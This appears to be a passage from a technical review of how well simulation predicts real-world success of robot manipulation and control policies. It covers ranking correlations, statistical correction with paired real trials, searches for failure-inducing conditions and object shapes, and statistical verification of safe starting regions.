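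| System | Success in simulation (%) | Success on the arm (%) | Overestimate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent with Galaxea 0.5 | 84 | 64 | 20 |
| Galaxea 0.5 | 67 | 53 | 13 |
| GR00T N1.7 | 56 | 24 | 31 |
| π0.5 | 49 | 18 | 31 |
| MolmoAct2-SO101 | 24 | 16 | 9 |

The systems rank in the same order in both columns, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. The correlation is 0.90, with a 95% interval from 0.66 to 0.97. The identical order is slightly lucky, because the last two systems differ by one success on the real arm.

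The overestimate arose partly because the real plastic bin was much lighter than the simulated one, so the arm easily knocked it out of place. GR00T N1.7 put a single object in the bin in all 9 simulated trials but in only 3 of 9 real ones. The developer had also shrunk many of the larger objects in simulation to 70–90% of their real size.

The clock for each trial stopped while the agent's language model was computing and the arm held still, so the results leave out a delay that would matter in use. The typical real trial took 197 seconds with the agent and 38 with Galaxea 0.5. A walking robot couldn't stop in the middle of a step to wait for the model.

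### When simulation is too pessimistic

*SO-101 Bench* recommends treating simulated success as an upper bound on real success. This bound fits its own results but isn't a general rule. In *SimFoundry*, Ranawaka, Wong and colleagues (2026) built a system that turns a video of a real scene into a simulated copy, and mainly tested policies trained on real data. Over seven tasks, the average correlation between simulated and real success was 0.911. Yet one policy stacked dishes successfully in every real attempt but in only 34% of simulated ones.

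By contrast, some policies trained on the system's own simulated data did better in simulation than on the real robot. One that used two arms to throw away trash succeeded in 97% of its simulated attempts but in none of its attempts on the real robot.

The clearest comparison uses one underlying model, π0.5, trained in two ways to put a marker in a drawer. The version trained on simulated data succeeded in 60% of attempts in simulation and 20% on the robot. For the version trained on real demonstrations, the rates were 20% and 60%. A team that compared them only in simulation would have picked the version that did worse on the robot. Ranawaka and colleagues kept the saved version of each policy with the best simulated score, which may have added to the difference because it favours lucky simulated results, especially for policies trained in the simulator.

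*Zero-HLM* is weaker evidence for the same pattern. It also compared a policy trained on real data with one trained on simulated data, and their order in simulation was the reverse of their order on the robot. On the robot, the two policies succeeded in 8 and 7 of 20 trials each (40% and 35%), so their order there depends on one success. Telling those two rates apart reliably would take about 1,470 trials per policy.

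Even a correct average can hide large errors on individual tasks. Wang and colleagues compared three policies on opening a fridge, carrying a cup and handling boxes from a conveyor. GR00T N1.7 averaged 53.3% both in simulation and on the real G1, but its simulated score was 5 points too high for the fridge, 20 points too high for the cup and 25 points too low for the conveyor. On average, the three policies ranked in the same order in both settings, with ten real trials per policy and task. However, the team trained a separate version of each policy for each setting, using simulated demonstrations for simulation and real ones for the robot. The comparison suggests that simulation can help to choose a type of policy, but it doesn't test whether one frozen policy behaves the same way in both settings.

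### Rankings and success rates

Simulation is much less reliable for estimating a policy's actual failure rate than for ranking policies. A ranking is what a team needs if it can put only one of five policies on the robot, but deciding whether a robot may work in a busy corridor requires the failure rate.

Subtracting the average error from simulated success rates doesn't make them accurate for each policy. Simulated success in *SO-101 Bench* was 21 points too high on average. Subtracting 21 points from each simulated score would predict 35% for GR00T N1.7 and 4% for MolmoAct2-SO101, but their real success rates were 24% and 16%. Each policy needs its own correction, which requires real trials of that policy.

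Simulation also helps identify which conditions are hard. In a separate experiment, *SO-101 Bench* compared a policy trained and tested on the real arm with one trained and tested in simulation. Across 15 combinations of task and object type, their success rates had a correlation of 0.86. In both settings, most failures with familiar objects were placement errors, while most failures with unfamiliar types of object came from choosing the wrong object or failing to grasp it. But the outcomes of matched individual trials agreed only 66% of the time, partly because the policies were trained differently and the objects weren't in exactly the same positions.

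### Correcting many simulated trials with a few real ones

*Prediction-powered inference* is a statistical method that combines a large number of cheap predictions with a small number of real measurements. Ranawaka and colleagues cite work by Badithela and colleagues, who applied it to robot policies and imperfect simulators. The testers run some layouts both in simulation and on the robot, and use the difference to correct the result of all the simulated trials:

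corrected success rate = average over all simulated trials + average of (real − simulated) over the paired trials

Galaxea 0.5 scored 60.8% on the full simulated benchmark. On the 45 paired layouts, it scored 13.3 percentage points lower on the real arm than in simulation, so the corrected estimate is 60.8 − 13.3 = 47.5%. This is lower than the 53% it scored in the real trials because the full benchmark was harder for it than the 45 layouts were.

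The correction is valid only if the paired layouts represent the full set, which is doubtful here because the real trials could include only the 40 benchmark objects that the developer still owned. The correction also has random error, since it is estimated from just 45 pairs. If simulated and real outcomes often disagree on the same layout, that error can outweigh the benefit of the extra simulation.

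That would have happened here. Simulated and real outcomes matched in 158 of the 225 pairs, or about 70%. The published totals imply that the corrected estimates would have about 30% more variance, on average, than estimates from the real trials alone. A more careful version gives the simulator a weight w:

estimate = real average + w × (average over all simulated trials − average over the paired simulated trials)

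Setting w = 1 gives the first formula, and setting w = 0 leaves out the simulated trials. The best weight for these data is about 0.36, and with it the estimate for Galaxea 0.5 becomes 51%. Even with unlimited simulated trials, the variance is only about 14% lower than with real trials alone, so the 45 real trials give an estimate about as precise as 52 would without simulation.

The gain is small because the simulator only weakly predicts the outcomes of individual trials. With the best weight, the variance falls by a fraction equal to the square of the correlation between simulated and real outcomes on the same layout. That correlation was only about 0.38 within each policy, although the correlation between simulated and real average scores across the five systems was 0.90. A simulator that ranks policies well can therefore save very few real trials. If the correlation within each policy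 were 0.9, the same 45 real trials would give as precise an estimate as about 237 real trials alone.

### Searching for failures

Random trials are inefficient at finding rare weaknesses, so testers can also search for them deliberately. Shi and colleagues did this by training a network to topple ANYmal.

Kim searched for the conditions in which a scripted pick-and-place controller starts to fail. Two simulated arms first made 10,000 attempts each, spread evenly over ranges of conditions such as the object's weight and the number of obstacles. One arm's conditions also included friction and the object's size and shape. That arm then made another 10,000 attempts in the ranges where it had succeeded 30% to 70% of the time. Small changes in conditions affect the outcome most in those ranges, while trials in conditions where the arm almost always succeeds or fails add little information.

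From the results for that arm, Kim derived an equation for the friction at which it succeeds half the time:

friction = (1.469 + 0.419m) / (3.691 − 1.400m)

where m is the object's mass in kilograms. For an object of 0.1 kilograms the equation gives 0.43. For 1 kilogram it gives 0.82, although Kim's text says 0.62.

The statistical model predicted failures slightly better after the focused trials. Given one failed and one successful attempt, it gave the failed one the higher risk 78.0% of the time, up from 75.4%. But the second version of the model had twice as much data, so the improvement may not come from the focused sampling. All the trials used a scripted controller in simulation, so the model may not hold for a learned policy or a physical arm.

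Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, searched for object shapes that make a frozen policy fail. They select a few points on a digital model of an object, either by hand or with the help of a vision-language model, and hold other points fixed. The search then works as follows:

1. A program moves the selected points by random amounts and bends the surface smoothly between them.
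2. The frozen policy handles each new shape in simulation from many starting positions.
3. The program keeps the shapes with the lowest success rates, changes some of their points again and repeats the process.

The search needs only the policy's success rate, so it works on any controller that can run in the simulator. For a policy that grasps household objects, the search reduced the success rate in simulation by an average of 76% relative to its original value.

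Goel and colleagues then printed two altered versions of a plug and had a real arm try to insert each one 40 times. Success fell from 90% with the normal plug to 22.5% and 55% with the altered ones, close to the 25% and 45% predicted in simulation. They trained the controller further in simulation on each altered plug and froze it again, which raised real success to 90% and 82.5%. The retrained controllers still inserted the normal plug in 85% and 95% of trials.

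Failure searches can show that a weakness exists, and testing a printed plug on hardware can confirm it. The searches don't show how often the robot will encounter such a shape in use. Their failure rates also can't be used as estimates for ordinary use, because a search deliberately favours certain conditions. With the same controller, Kim's arm succeeded in 33.3% of the evenly spread trials and 63.9% of the focused ones. A search in simulation also misses any shape that causes problems only on the real robot.

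### What does statistical verification guarantee?

In August 2026, Curcio and colleagues published a pipeline that builds a statistical test into training. It produces a frozen policy and a *verified region*, a set of starting states from which the policy is very likely to behave safely. They tried it on a cart that balances a pole and on a drone. For the cart, safe behaviour included staying within 35 centimetres of the centre and keeping the pole within 46 degrees of upright.

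Training begins with a small region calculated from a simple linear model of the machine. The program trains a policy there and tests it on new random scenarios, each with a starting state and any disturbances. If the policy breaks a safety limit or its total reward falls below a set minimum, the program adds that scenario to the training set and tries again. Once the policy passes, the program enlarges the region and repeats the process until it can't find a policy that passes.

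With the settings used, a pass means, with 99% confidence, that at most 1% of the scenarios drawn from the region break a safety limit or miss the minimum reward. As in the calculation for hardware trials, 0.99ⁿ must be no more than 0.01, which takes 459 scenarios in a row without a failure. Curcio and colleagues report violation rates of 0%, which means that the test found no violations, but the true rate could still be as high as 1%.

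The guarantee covers simulated scenarios of a fixed length, with the starting states and disturbances that the team chose, but not the physical machine. The 1% risk of a wrong result applies to each test separately, so a team that tests many policies would have to divide the risk among the tests, as Dejavu does.

The final regions were 6.14 times as large as the starting region for the cart and 224 times as large for the drone. If these figures refer to volume, both correspond to a region about 57% wider in each dimension, because the cart's state has 4 dimensions and the drone's has 12.

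On hardware, the final policies balanced the pole and flew the drone through its course, even with a powerful fan blowing on them. The linear controller that defined the starting region was mathematically proven stable for its simplified model, but it failed in the drone test with the fan. Curcio and colleagues conclude from the early policies' failures in Gazebo that a large verified region is essential for transfer. But the final policies had also trained for longer, and the course may have taken the early ones outside their small verified regions, so the size of the region may not be the only reason the early policies failed.
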